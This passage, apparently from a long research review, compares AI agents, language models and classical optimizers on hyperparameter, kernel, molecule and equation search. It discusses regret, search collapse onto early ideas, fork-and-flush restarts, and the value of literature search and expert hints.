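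The score of the hybrid, CMA-ES with Opus 4.6, sets a lower limit on the other methods' regret. If its measured average is close to its true score, the confined agent's regret was at least 0.0165 and TPE's at least 0.0029. The limit also applies to the agents that could rewrite the code, because they could have set the same 14 constants to the same values. Under the same assumption, the regret of the Opus 4.6 agent in that group was at least 0.0031. The hybrid's own regret is unknown. Ferreira and colleagues divided each of the 13 numerical settings into five intervals, giving about 1.2 billion cells, and the methods they measured tried settings in between 29 and 805 of them.

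Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues write that the Opus 4.6 agent falls short of TPE, but the gap is 0.0002, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.0019 for TPE and 0.0027 for the agent. With only three seeds each, the two are tied. CMA-ES varied more, with a best seed of 0.9741 and a worst of 0.9829. The confined agent trailed TPE by 0.0136, which is far outside this variation.

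That deficit was measured with Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers switched off its thinking mode, so it answered without working through the problem first. They did not run a frontier model on the confined search for the full 24 hours. When the agent could edit code, replacing Qwen3.5-27B with Opus 4.6 improved the result from 0.9814 to 0.9770, although switching to Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve it. A stronger model might also do much better on the 14 settings.

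### Combining a model with an optimizer

In the hybrid, which Ferreira and colleagues call Centaur, CMA-ES proposes every candidate. In 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal along with CMA-ES's current mean m, step size σ and covariance matrix C, the five best candidates and the last 20 trials. The model can then replace the proposal, and CMA-ES updates its sampling distribution from the result either way.

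In one run, a Qwen model revised a CMA-ES proposal that had batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and layers that each attend to the full preceding text. The model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, which suit the hardware better, and gave every layer a short attention window, which saves memory. It also raised a learning rate. The revised proposal gave the best result so far. CMA-ES could have found these values only by trial and error. But when Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the mean result was 0.9902, much worse than with CMA-ES alone.

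A more recent experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 separates the model's knowledge from its skill at searching. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) used mathematical test functions with known optima, so they could measure regret directly. They renamed the variables and moved the optima because the models could otherwise solve some of the functions in a single guess. With these changes, LLAMBO and Centaur did far worse than a classical optimizer, and sometimes worse than random sampling. Centaur had won on autoresearch, where the settings had familiar names and the model knew sensible values for them, but it had no such knowledge of the disguised functions.

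The classical method in this experiment was Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives each untested candidate a predicted score and an uncertainty. It tests a candidate that combines a good prediction with a large uncertainty, so that it doesn't only test candidates close to those already tried. Brunzema and colleagues also built an agent that could consult such an optimizer and accept, adjust or overrule its suggestions. This agent matched the classical optimizer on the disguised functions. A second test involved tuning the settings of real neural networks, and the models received a description of the task. The agent and LLAMBO started strongly, but all three methods ended with very similar results.

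*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the original agent-only loop on autoresearch with one that used the same coding model and added Bayesian optimization. Both started at 1.0069 bits per byte. The agent-only loop levelled off near 0.9767 after about 255 runs, while the combined loop continued down to 0.9342. A longer agent-only search of 875 experiments ended near 0.956, so the first plateau was not the limit even without an optimizer. The comparison rests on single example runs, and the combined loop also had the advantage that the model could add new settings for the optimizer to search when progress stalled.

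Yu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on their method's average regret, assuming, among other things, that the statistical model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. One term in the bound is the distance from the best achievable candidate to the nearest one that the language model might propose. Nobody can calculate that distance without already knowing the best achievable candidate. The bound therefore helps explain what could go wrong in a search, but it can't be used to certify a search's result.

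### The case that agents search architectures

Ferreira and colleagues' confined agent made small adjustments to a given design. Li argues that agents do more when they have real design choices. In the dashcam project, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose among six backbones (pretrained networks that turn video frames into numbers) and five encoders (which process the resulting sequence). They also chose the loss function and the training settings.

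Li grouped the designs by backbone and encoder and found that differences between groups accounted for 94% of the variation in average precision, while hyperparameters within a group accounted for 6%. The agents eventually concentrated on the V-JEPA 2 backbone, which all of the 100 best designs used. In Li's main comparison, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985 after 50 experiments, while randomly drawn designs reached 0.965.

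The 94% measures how much the architectures differ in quality, not how well the agents chose among them. A random search can also produce a high figure. In Li's supporting result from a second dataset, architecture explains 75% of the variation among 31 randomly drawn designs. The 94% also depends on the size of the groups, and drops to 50% with ten designs from each. Among designs with V-JEPA 2, the encoder explains only 3.5% of the variation, so the architectural decision that mattered was mostly the choice of one backbone out of six. Ten random draws would have an 84% chance of including V-JEPA 2 (1 − (5/6)¹⁰). The agents spent the first ten days on backbones made for still images. They may still deserve credit if V-JEPA 2 was among the six only because they had suggested it.

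Bugs complicate the comparison further. People found and fixed four between 25 and 27 February, near the end of the 27-day project. One had caused the software to evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Two others had made it ignore the agents' chosen loss function or pooling method, so some log entries described candidates that nobody had tested. Li therefore bases the main comparison on the 3,003 experiments that followed the last fix. But by then the agents had seen the results of more than 7,000 experiments, so their "first 50" came after weeks of search, while the random baseline had no earlier results to build on.

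That baseline is also small. Its 172 designs give a 95% chance of including one from the top 1.7% of the space, and a longer random search might have narrowed the gap. Li also shuffled the 3,003 later experiments into random order. After 50 experiments, the shuffled sequence reached 0.9876 on average, slightly more than the 0.9852 the agents reached in the original order. So as a group, the agents' designs were much better than random ones, but later designs in this phase were not noticeably better than earlier ones.

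These scores also do not fit the scale used for the agents' best design, which scored 0.9245. Li does not explain the difference, so the size of the agents' advantage over random search is uncertain.

After the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, their instructions required them to spend part of their effort on other designs, and their proposals became more varied again. Li's project is good evidence that agents with such instructions can find a productive region of a large design space. It didn't run a classical optimizer from scratch on the same space, so it doesn't contradict Ferreira and colleagues' finding that classical methods are better at tuning a fixed list of settings.

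### The same number of independent proposals

Random designs are a weak baseline for a language model, because its training lets it propose sensible designs before it sees any results. A researcher can test whether the loop itself helps by asking the same model for the same number of proposals without showing it any earlier ones. If the loop does no better, the gain came from what the model learned in training and the number of attempts.

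Pan Li (2026) ran this test on equation discovery in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*. The model receives data generated by an unknown formula and has to propose the formula. Pan Li used 25 problems with three seeds each, for 75 cases, and allowed a DeepSeek model 100 calls per case. In one version, every call was independent. In another, the model saw the best earlier formulas and had to improve on them. In the third, it received several good formulas and was told to combine their best parts. A case counts as solved if the mean squared error, relative to the variation in the data, is below one in a million on inputs outside the range of the training data.

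| How the model made its proposals | Median error | Cases solved (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.049 | 16 |
| By improving on earlier formulas | 0.045 | 16 |
| By combining earlier formulas | 0.200 | 11 |

Seeing earlier results made almost no difference, and instructions to combine them made things worse. The quality of the first proposals largely decided the outcome. In a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful case, the successful one had a 96% chance of having the better initial proposals. Gideoni and colleagues likewise found simple sampling competitive with more elaborate methods that evolve code.

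Independent proposals also give a version of the random-sampling guarantee. With 59 proposals, there is a 95% chance that at least one is among the best 5% of what this model would propose in response to this prompt. The guarantee covers only the model's own range of ideas, so asking more times will not produce a formula outside that range.

Recombining terms from the same proposals did help. Pan Li split the 100 independent formulas into their terms, added some standard mathematical terms, and had an ordinary program search for the combination of up to six terms that best fitted the training data. This solved 50 of the 75 cases, and no single proposal needed to contain the whole answer. Giving the results back to the language model for four more rounds left the number of solved cases between 47 and 51. The standard terms alone, without the model's, solved 35. On a second set of 90 cases,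 which was not used to develop the method, the standard terms alone solved 24 and the combined list solved 23, so the model's terms did not increase the number of exact solutions there.

Pan Li also found a task where keeping earlier results helped. In online bin packing, a program must place items of different sizes into as few bins as possible without knowing what comes next, and the DeepSeek model wrote the rule for choosing a bin. On easy instances, no form of evolution was significantly better than independent proposals. On hard instances, a search that kept a population of programs outside the model and recombined them beat independent proposals in seven of nine cases and tied in the other two. Showing the model its best earlier programs won five cases, lost three and tied one, a result that chance could explain. The hard test had only nine cases. All of these comparisons also used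 DeepSeek, and a stronger model might learn more from its earlier attempts.

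## Why agents keep refining their early ideas

Showing the DeepSeek model its best earlier formulas did not help it find better ones. In searches that last for days, an agent's earlier results can even hinder it. Ideas that scored well early shape most later proposals, so the agent may spend the rest of its budget on small improvements to a mediocre approach.

### Selection favours whatever worked first

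In autoresearch, every edit starts from the current script. Once the agent has kept a nine-layer network, later experiments are variations on that network until something beats it. Keeping a population of programs weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. If eight of the ten best programs use the same approach, most new programs will use it too, even if it got ahead only because the agent tried it first.

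Ran and colleagues distinguish a candidate from the *design principle* behind it, which is the idea that a whole family of candidates shares. One of their tasks is to write a fast GPU kernel for attention, the step in which a language model looks back over the preceding text. A kernel can work through that text in one long pass, or it can split the text into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. These are two principles. Dozens of kernels that split the text into blocks of different sizes are different candidates with the same principle. In symbols, the next candidate x comes from a mixture over principles p, given the history H:

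q(x | H) = Σ P(p | H) × q(x | p, H)

Selection raises P(p | H) for principles that have already scored well. When nearly all the probability is on one principle, the loop can keep producing new candidates indefinitely without trying a new idea.

A run's final result then depends heavily on early luck. In *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a loop searched ten times for an oscillator's equation. Runs that had not found a good equation within the first few iterations rarely found one later. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly. After seeing this in pilot runs, the researchers barred the agents from starting to write their paper in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough.

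### A rough first version against a polished rival

Suppose approach A reaches a loss of 0.990 in its first version and 0.975 after tuning, while approach B starts at 0.985 and could reach 0.960. If the agent tries B right after the first version of A, it keeps B and tunes it to 0.960. If the agent tunes A first, it rejects B because 0.985 is worse than 0.975. The approaches and the rule for keeping changes are the same in both cases, but the order decides the result because the second case compares an untuned B with a tuned A.

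Ran and colleagues measured how often new approaches appear in kernel search. They ran the evolutionary loop ExLLM 80 times on four operations, with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5, and allowed 200 attempts per run. Across all the runs, a new approach appeared 186 times, not counting the first one in each run.

| First kernel of the new approach | Cases | Median number of further kernels | Never tried again |
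|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than the best so far | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

The pattern remains when Ran and colleagues leave out approaches that appeared near the end of the budget. This does not prove that the loops were wrong to drop the new approaches, since a slow first kernel can indicate a poor approach. But in 18 of the 186 cases, the new approach was one that an expert had used in a fast kernel, and 16 of those 18 started out slower than the best so far. In one run, Sonnet 5's first kernel using the expert's approach took almost four times as long as the best so far. The loop produced 63 more kernels with that approach, and the fastest took a third less time than the expert's. In another Sonnet 5 run, the first kernel using the expert's approach came at attempt 127 and was 2.3 times slower than the best so far,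 and the loop never tried that approach again.

None of the 18 cases came from GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5, whose final kernels were on average more than 20 times slower than the expert's. These models may never have proposed the expert's approach, in which case a rule that kept candidates for longer would not have helped.

### How the history carries old reasoning forward

A language model generates its next proposal from all the text in its context. After a hundred experiments, most of that text is about one approach, which makes another proposal of the same kind more likely. Smith (2026) suggests in *The Little Scientist* that this may be why an agent that designed algorithms for finding patterns in DNA kept getting stuck.

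Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, tracked the change in agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On a programming-contest problem about drawing rectangles on a grid, a single agent's edits shrank from about 100 lines to a few by the time it had spent four dollars. Its reasoning tokens per proposal also fell to a third or less. This could be harmless, since a good program may need only small changes. To test this, they took runs that had stopped improving and continued each in two ways, one where agents kept their history and one where they restarted from the best program with an empty context. Each agent made 30 more proposals.

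| Setup | Gain with history | Gain after forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents that see one another's programs | 1.4% | 9.2% |

The model, the starting program and the number of proposals were the same, so only the history or chance could explain the difference. Chance is a real concern because each figure is the average of three repeats on one problem, and the 9.2% has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Still, forgetting did better on average in all three setups, and it cost little more than half as much because the shorter context was cheaper to process. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a run on another task in which every improvement came right after a context reset.

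A long history can also lead an agent to conclude that nothing is left to find. Another of Tan and colleagues' tasks was to speed up a program for a simulated processor, starting from 147,734 clock cycles. At 1,710 cycles, one agent wrote, "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration". The same agent later reached 1,644, and a team that periodically forgot its history reached 1,077. In the three single-agent runs on this task, 532 of 763 turns produced no new program, and the agent ended nearly all of them by declaring a plateau. These turns used two thirds of the money.

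In one stretch of eleven such turns, the agent did have a new idea. It first rejected the idea because of a mistaken estimate of the resources it needed. After correcting the estimate, it still didn't try the idea because it seemed too complex and risky. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a similar aversion to risk after failed experiments.

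Written notes can have the same effect as a long conversation. In one DeepSeek run on the larger of Ran and colleagues' two networks, ExLLM's final notes allowed only nodes from a list of eight. Each set has five nodes, so this left 56 of the 3.8 billion possible sets. On average, the DeepSeek runs on this network ended with 5.9 times the error of the best published set.

### Eight runs in five regions

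If early ideas influence a run this much, runs that start with different ideas should reach different results. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran one agent eight times on the same task with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent had to write a program that visits 40 squares of a grid in a given order, using as few actions as possible. Each run had a budget of about $100 in model use, and a typical run took 80 hours. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and most runs spent long stretches on a plateau. Scoring is deterministic, so noise does not explain the spread. The worst run's regret was at least 31.7.

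Cai and colleagues mapped the programs that the runs produced. A language model first replaced each program with a description of what it does, so that coding style would not affect the comparison. The model then answered thousands of questions of the form "is A's approach closer to B's or to C's?", and an algorithm placed the programs on a plane to fit the answers. Each run stayed mostly within one of five regions of the map, which Cai and colleagues call *idea basins*.

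The map depends on a language model's judgement of similarity, but it is not arbitrary. Over five tasks, such maps correctly predicted 85% of answers that the algorithm had not used, compared with 50% by chance and 56% from knowing only which run each program came from. The regions are less clear on some tasks. In job-shop scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs on shared machines as early as possible, the regions overlapped, runs moved freely between them, and the final scores differed less.

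### Forking and flushing

The remedy that Cai and colleagues propose makes use of the differences between runs:

1. Four agents start from scratch, each with about 6% of the total budget.
2. The agent with the highest score becomes the leader and works alone until a third of the budget is gone.
3. Four agents each receive a copy of the leader's files (the fork) but start with an empty conversation (the flush). Each gets another 6% of the budget.
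4. The best of the four becomes the new leader, and the work of the other three is thrown away.
5. The leader works alone until two thirds of the budget is gone. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat, and the last leader spends whatever remains.

The three rounds with four agents use about 72% of the budget, so the line of work that survives to the end receives only about 46% of the total budget. A single run spends the whole budget on one line.

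Cai and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks at equal budgets. They used GPT-5.5 for the two largest tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra for the other 11. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run of any method scored 0 and the best scored 1. They also tested each half of the remedy separately on 11 of the tasks.

| Method | 13 tasks | 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
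| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | – |
| Flush without forking | – | 0.55 |
| Fork without flushing | – | 0.57 |
| Fork and flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The rescaling gives every task equal weight, however small the differences in score. In a task about ordering 1,000 elements, fork-and-flush doubled the average score from 24.6 to 49.5, but in a task about placing relay hubs, it raised the score only from 72.59 to 72.81. A rescaled score of 1 means only that no run did better.

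Flushing alone was unreliable, raising the average score on six of the 11 tasks and lowering it on five. One run on a shape-packing task suggests why it works better with forking. Of the four agents that took over the leader's files, three stayed where the leader had been. The fourth jumped to a different region of the map with its first submission, and the run ended at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median single run. If each fresh agent had a one-in-four chance of leaving the region, a single flush would usually fail, but at least one of four agents would leave 68% of the time.

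Asking agents for a new approach made no measurable difference to how often they won. In each round, two of the four agents had instructions to choose a fundamentally different approach from the current one. These agents won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

On 12 of the 13 tasks, fork-and-flush had the highest average. The exception was a code-breaking task with 200 puzzles from ten families of graded difficulty. Single runs solved 155.3 puzzles on average, fork-and-flush 144.6 and the best of four shorter runs 141.1. Forking alone and flushing alone also did worse than single runs. Single runs may have done better here because they worked steadily on one line, while the other methods either split the budget or discarded useful context. *FML-bench* (2026) proposes a similar general rule, that refining one candidate works well when improvements are plentiful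 and broader exploration works better when they are rare.

Cai and colleagues first tried to fork only when a run had reached a plateau, but 15 of 25 such runs used up their budgets before the trigger fired. Tiny improvements kept restarting the clock, so a run could creep upwards within a poor region and never count as stuck. Yan and colleagues use a measure that takes the size of each improvement into account. If lower scores are better and r is the target, an improvement from s₁ to s₂ closes this share of the remaining gap:

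R = (s₁ − s₂) / (s₁ − r)

When a running average of R falls too low, the loop returns to an earlier state and drops the history since then. The best achievable value, r, is zero for an equation that should fit the data exactly, but it has to be a guess for a training script because nobody knows the best achievable bits per byte.

### Different code, same approach

Cai and colleagues' map shows that runs stay in one region, but a run in one region may simply have found the best one. Ran and colleagues therefore diagnose what they call principle-level collapse with a test in three parts:

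- **Gap:** the best result is far worse than a reference solution. A kernel must take at least twice as long as the expert's, for example.
- **Narrowing:** the best candidates follow very few principles.
- **Plateau:** progress has almost stopped with at least 30% of the budget left.

A run that meets all three conditions is strong evidence of collapse. A run that has a gap but meets only one of the other two conditions is usually limited evidence. If there is no gap, the test does not find collapse, however narrow the search was.

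Nobody can observe principles directly, so the test uses stand-ins. For molecules, the stand-in is the scaffold, the core structure that stays the same while the attached groups change. For kernels, a language model labels the way each one organizes the computation. The test then calculates an effective count from the share pᵢ of the best candidates that follow principle i:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

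If 50 candidates are split evenly between two principles, N is 2. If 49 follow the first principle and only one follows the second, N is 1.10 because the second is rarely used, though a simple count would still give two. A kernel search counts as narrow if N is at most 2 among the ten fastest kernels.

Ran and colleagues applied the test to 161 runs on molecules, kernels and the larger network. They found at least limited support for collapse in 78.3% of the runs and strong support in 55.3%. The exact figures depend on the thresholds they chose. Among 82 of the kernel runs, 49 met all three conditions, but only 36 would have done so if the plateau had to leave half the budget unused.

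Much of this would have been hard to see from the candidates' code alone. With GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5, the code of the fastest kernels varied a good deal. The average distance between kernels was 0.55 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 (two kernels share all their five-token sequences) to 1 (they share none). But the average effective number of approaches among the fastest kernels was only 1.03 to 1.14 for each of the four main models, which means the loops kept rewriting the code mostly without changing how it organized the computation.

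The same thing happens in autoresearch. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on four language-model tasks. Over 500 iterations, the text of the edits remained just as varied, but the number of groups they formed when sorted by purpose fell by 50 to 70%. For one task, fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, the paper also sorted the accepted edits into nine categories, such as changes to the learning rate. By the formula above, the effective number of categories fell from 5.8 at iteration 30 to 3.3 at iteration 300. GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B also narrowed their search on this task.

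### When narrowing does no harm

A loop that has tried every approach and found the best one will also end up with a narrow set of top candidates. Ran and colleagues tested this possibility with a kernel for RMSNorm, a simple operation that rescales the numbers passing through a network. In 24 of 25 runs, the fastest kernels followed at most two effective approaches, as narrow a range as in the failed searches. Yet all 25 runs produced kernels that took less than half as long as the expert's. The searches on the dolphin network also narrowed and ended close to the known optimum.

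Narrowing to early ideas is not by itself evidence of failure. Even when a better result is known to be possible, narrowing may not be the reason the agent missed it. The model may have lacked the skill to write a fast kernel with any approach. When Ran and colleagues told it which principle the reference solution used, only some runs improved.

### Adding variety

One way to widen a narrow search is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely tokens more often. Ran and colleagues raised it to 1.3 in the search for molecules, where the best known molecule scores 4.699. The average score for the three models that allow this setting rose only from 4.045 to 4.086. GPT-5.4 accounted for the whole gain, and its runs varied widely. For Qwen3.5, the number of runs with strong support for collapse fell from four out of five to none, but the average score also fell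 slightly.

He et al. also raised the temperature in autoresearch, from 0.7 to 1.2. Averaged over their four tasks, the effective number of categories at the end was 3.5, compared with 3.3 at the lower temperature.

Another option is to combine models with different training. Ran and colleagues let GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash take part in the same search. Far fewer of the proposals were repeats than with the newer models, but there is no sign that adding the second model raised the average score. The pair averaged 4.165, which is higher than the four main models' 4.028 but slightly lower than the 4.190 GPT-4o averaged by itself. Both models are old, and a pair of current ones might do better.

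A system called MCCE combines several models and trains one of them during the search. It had the best average score of these methods, 4.288, and its runs plateaued late, after 85% of the budget on average. Even so, the effective number of scaffolds among its best molecules was only 1.7. Of the 65 molecule runs that added some form of variety, including web search, 53.8% still showed strong evidence of collapse, and only four scored above 4.6.

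### What plateaus and repeated runs can show

A plateau shows that one agent, with one history, has stopped finding better candidates, but higher scores may still be possible. Tan and colleagues' agents often got past their plateaus once they no longer had the history of how they reached them. Repeating the whole search provides more information, but what we can conclude from it depends on whether the runs agree.

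If several runs search the same space under the same conditions and their final scores differ by more than the noise, the best result shows that the worse runs did not reach the optimum. It doesn't show how close the best run came, and that run's regret could be zero or very large. On the task of ordering 1,000 elements, the best single run in Cai and colleagues' comparison scored 30.3, but one of the fork-and-flush runs scored 66.8.

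Agreement is harder to interpret, because runs can agree when all of them succeed or when all of them fail. Cai and colleagues showed this by giving three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes a logic puzzle whose difficulty could be adjusted by changing the number of variables. They compared the models' results with those of a strong conventional solver. Repeated runs agreed when the puzzle was easy and when it was far too hard for the model. The runs differed most when the model achieved about half of what the solver did.

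A model may also never propose a particular approach, however many times it is run. Even if each run has a 10% chance of finding an approach, eight independent runs will all miss it 43% of the time. On the ordering task, five results from the best-of-four method averaged 26.2, with a standard deviation of only 1.2, although 66.8 was possible.

Changing the search method may not remove the blind spot. Smith compared ten versions of a research loop with independent proposals from the same model, and seven did no better. On new genetic data, the best algorithm from a loop and the best independent proposal scored within 0.002 of each other. Smith concludes that both drew on what the model had learned in training. That explains the similar scores even if neither algorithm is close to the best achievable.

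Trying a different model can sometimes show that a better result is achievable. On one of Ran and colleagues' kernel tasks, all five GPT-5.4 runs ended at about 37.5 times the expert's running time, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Claude Sonnet 5, in the same loop with the same number of attempts, averaged 10.4 times the expert's time. From the GPT-5.4 runs alone, 37.5 might have looked like the limit.

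## What published knowledge adds to an agent's search

Claude Sonnet 5's faster kernels showed that GPT-5.4 had stopped well short of what was possible. A published result can also reveal such a gap, but the basic autoresearch cycle has no step for finding published results. Its agent proposes changes based on what the language model learned in training and the scores of earlier candidates. A human researcher would usually survey the field first to learn which methods exist, how well the best ones work, which have failed and what is provably impossible.

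The two starting points overlap, because a language model's training data includes a great deal of published work. The important questions are how much of that work the model can recall and how much the agent gains by reading more during the search.

### What the model remembers

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, compare language models with classical optimizers such as CMA-ES, which adjust their own parameters after each result. In a research loop, the model's parameters θ stay fixed, and only the context cₖ, which holds the earlier candidates and their results, changes:

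xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ)

Feedback seems to change the model's input but not how the model processes it, so a loop should do well when the model's training covered similar solutions and worse when it did not.

Redko and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder-Next and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write GPU kernels in CUDA, which is common in public code, and in TVM IR, which is much rarer. The models had up to five rounds of feedback. Over those rounds, the number of kernels that compiled and gave correct results generally rose in CUDA but fell in TVM IR, although the TVM task started from a correct program. When the researchers shrank the inputs to unusual sizes, a classical tuner called MetaSchedule beat the language-model agent on about 70% of kernels. Stating the input size in the prompt made no measurable difference, because the models kept using the same general-purpose settings.

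TVM IR may also be harder to write, so training need not explain the whole gap between the languages. Redko and colleagues discuss one remedy, retrieval, which lets the agent look up relevant material as it works.

An agent can also fail to use a method its model has learned. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), a language model wrote new search rules for an autoresearch loop. The rules included versions of textbook methods such as tabu search, which forbids recently tried moves. With these rules, the loop improved its score by 0.045 ± 0.030, about five times the improvement without them. The rules seem to have forced the agent to try changes it otherwise avoided.

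### What a survey can supply

A survey can give an agent alternatives to try, a reference solution to measure its results against, and sometimes a proof that a goal is impossible. For example, an agent trying to beat the record for the kissing number in 8 dimensions can stop once it reads the proof that the known arrangement is the best achievable.

SkyPilot's *research driven agents* describes a case where a simple limit would have saved some work. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs in the cloud, asked the coding agent Claude Code to speed up llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Working only from the code, the agent first tried four ways of making the arithmetic faster, and none had an effect larger than the noise. To generate each token, the processor has to read the whole model from memory, so

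tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

The model took up 606 MiB and ran at about 49 tokens per second, which means the processor was already reading about 30 GB per second. That is close to the machine's limit, so faster arithmetic could hardly help. The resulting limit on tokens per second applies only to this model on this machine, and a smaller model file would raise it.

The agent then read papers and the code of competing projects. It noticed that the GPU versions of llama.cpp merge two operations into one pass over the data, while the CPU version did them separately. It also found that llama.cpp already included one rival's best idea, so there was no need to try it. Another idea, from a paper, was incompatible with the model's compressed format. SkyPilot kept five of more than 30 experiments. It credits two of the five to a rival project's code and llama.cpp's GPU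 code, and found that reading code had been more useful than reading papers.

The reading clearly changed what the agent tried, but its effect on speed is doubtful. SkyPilot's headline result is a 15% increase in text generation speed, from 41.4 to 47.6 tokens per second, with an option called flash attention switched on. The 41.4 average had a standard deviation of 19.2, and SkyPilot recommends trusting only results whose standard deviation is below 2% of the mean. With that option off, the original program had already reached 48.9 tokens per second. The merged operation that the agent copied from the GPU versions had no measurable effect by itself. The most reliable gain, a 2.5% increase in prompt processing speed, came from three other changes.

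A survey can also show which ideas have already been published. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that was planning a router, a component that chooses which of several trained models to use. The system searched for papers, read the most relevant ones in full, and followed their references and the papers that cited them. Three rounds of this took under two hours. The system found a closely related paper that a manual review had missed, and another whose stated limitation was exactly the gap the project meant to fill.

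### The same loop with and without papers

A controlled test needs two versions of a loop that differ only in their access to literature. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison close to this. In its system, one model plans five to ten search queries, a second searches the web and summarizes the results, and a third turns them into a proposal with pseudocode. A coding model then implements the proposal, and the loop scores it and stores it for use in later rounds.

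The loop ran with and without the research step on two tasks. One was to improve an algorithm that predicts the side effects of drugs. The algorithm's score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it. The other task was to pack between 26 and 32 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The average sum was 2.735 without research and 2.981 with it.

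The research step also added extra planning and a written proposal before any coding, so the papers may not explain all of the improvement. The comparison covers only two tasks and doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs. It used o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

Ran and colleagues did a similar test with newer models, on a search for molecules. The score adds up five properties, such as how drug-like a molecule is and how strongly it acts on certain proteins, and cannot exceed 5. The reference solution is the best molecule from 100 runs in an earlier study, and it scores 4.699. When the loop could search literature and databases, the mean best score over four models rose from 4.028 to 4.108. This closed only 12% of the gap to the reference, and the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between repeats, 0.121. But the search became more varied,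 and the number of runs with strong evidence of principle-level collapse fell from 16 to 9 out of 20.

A larger gain can mean that the agent has found a published answer. *PACE* (2026) tested an agent that writes mathematical proofs. The agent completed 35.3% of the proofs without web access, 39.2% with a frozen collection of older literature, and 56.9% with the live web, where the published solutions may be available. The percentages are consistent with a set of 51 problems, which would mean the older literature added only two proofs. A copied proof is still useful to someone who just needs a proof, but it is little evidence of how well the agent searches.

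### Expert hints in the prompt

Published knowledge can also reach an agent through its instructions. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, running on Gemini 2.5 models. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt lists the best known sum as 2.635, names a suitable numerical optimizer, and includes advice to use circles of different sizes, mix regular patterns and place larger circles near the centre. All three runs with this prompt found the best packing from an earlier ShinkaEvolve study, compared with one run in three when the prompt gave only minimal hints.

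Six runs are too few to be sure of the difference. If the prompts had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with the expert prompt would still succeed 20% of the time.

The same expert prompt made two simpler methods worse. Independent sampling dropped from 2.632 to 2.626, and a method that shows the model some of its earlier programs dropped from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that whoever wrote the prompt was correcting ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make. In an earlier version of the study, though, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing with 1,000 samples when its prompt included a ready-made function for calculating the largest possible radii.

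### Naming the better principle

An agent that searches the literature must find the useful idea, recognize it and apply it. Ran and colleagues removed the first two steps by telling the model which design principle the reference solution used, without revealing the solution. The table shows each model's average best molecule score and the results of the web-search test.

| Model | No help | Web search | Principle named after 40% of the budget | Principle named at the start |
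|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.998 | 4.192 | 4.699 | 4.699 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.975 | 4.048 | 4.485 | 4.617 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.047 | 4.062 | 4.021 | 4.264 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.091 | 4.132 | 3.994 | 4.020 |

DeepSeek reached the reference score in every run once it knew the principle, so a lack of skill at building such molecules doesn't explain its low scores without help. With web access alone it averaged only 4.192, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right idea or recognizing its value. The principle did not help Qwen3.5, and it helped GPT-5.4 only when provided at the start.

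No model was better at using advice on every task. On the larger of the two networks, naming the principle partway through cut Qwen3.5's average error by 53%, DeepSeek's by 33% and GPT-5.4's by 27%. Sonnet 5 did not improve, although it had gained much on molecules.

For GPU kernels, Ran and colleagues also varied how much the hint revealed. The vaguest hint warned that the search might have settled on an approach too early and encouraged trying a fundamentally different one. The second named the expert's approach, and the most detailed also outlined how to implement it. In the table, a hinted run counts as better or worse if it was more than about 5% faster or slower than a matching run without the hint. A speed ratio above 1 means the hinted runs were faster on average.

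| Hint | When | Runs | Better | Worse | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | At the start | 48 | 28 | 12 | 1.17 |
| Approach named | At the start | 46 | 14 | 21 | 0.83 |
| Approach and outline | At the start | 46 | 20 | 15 | 1.07 |
| Vague warning | Once the search had narrowed | 41 | 12 | 10 | 1.11 |
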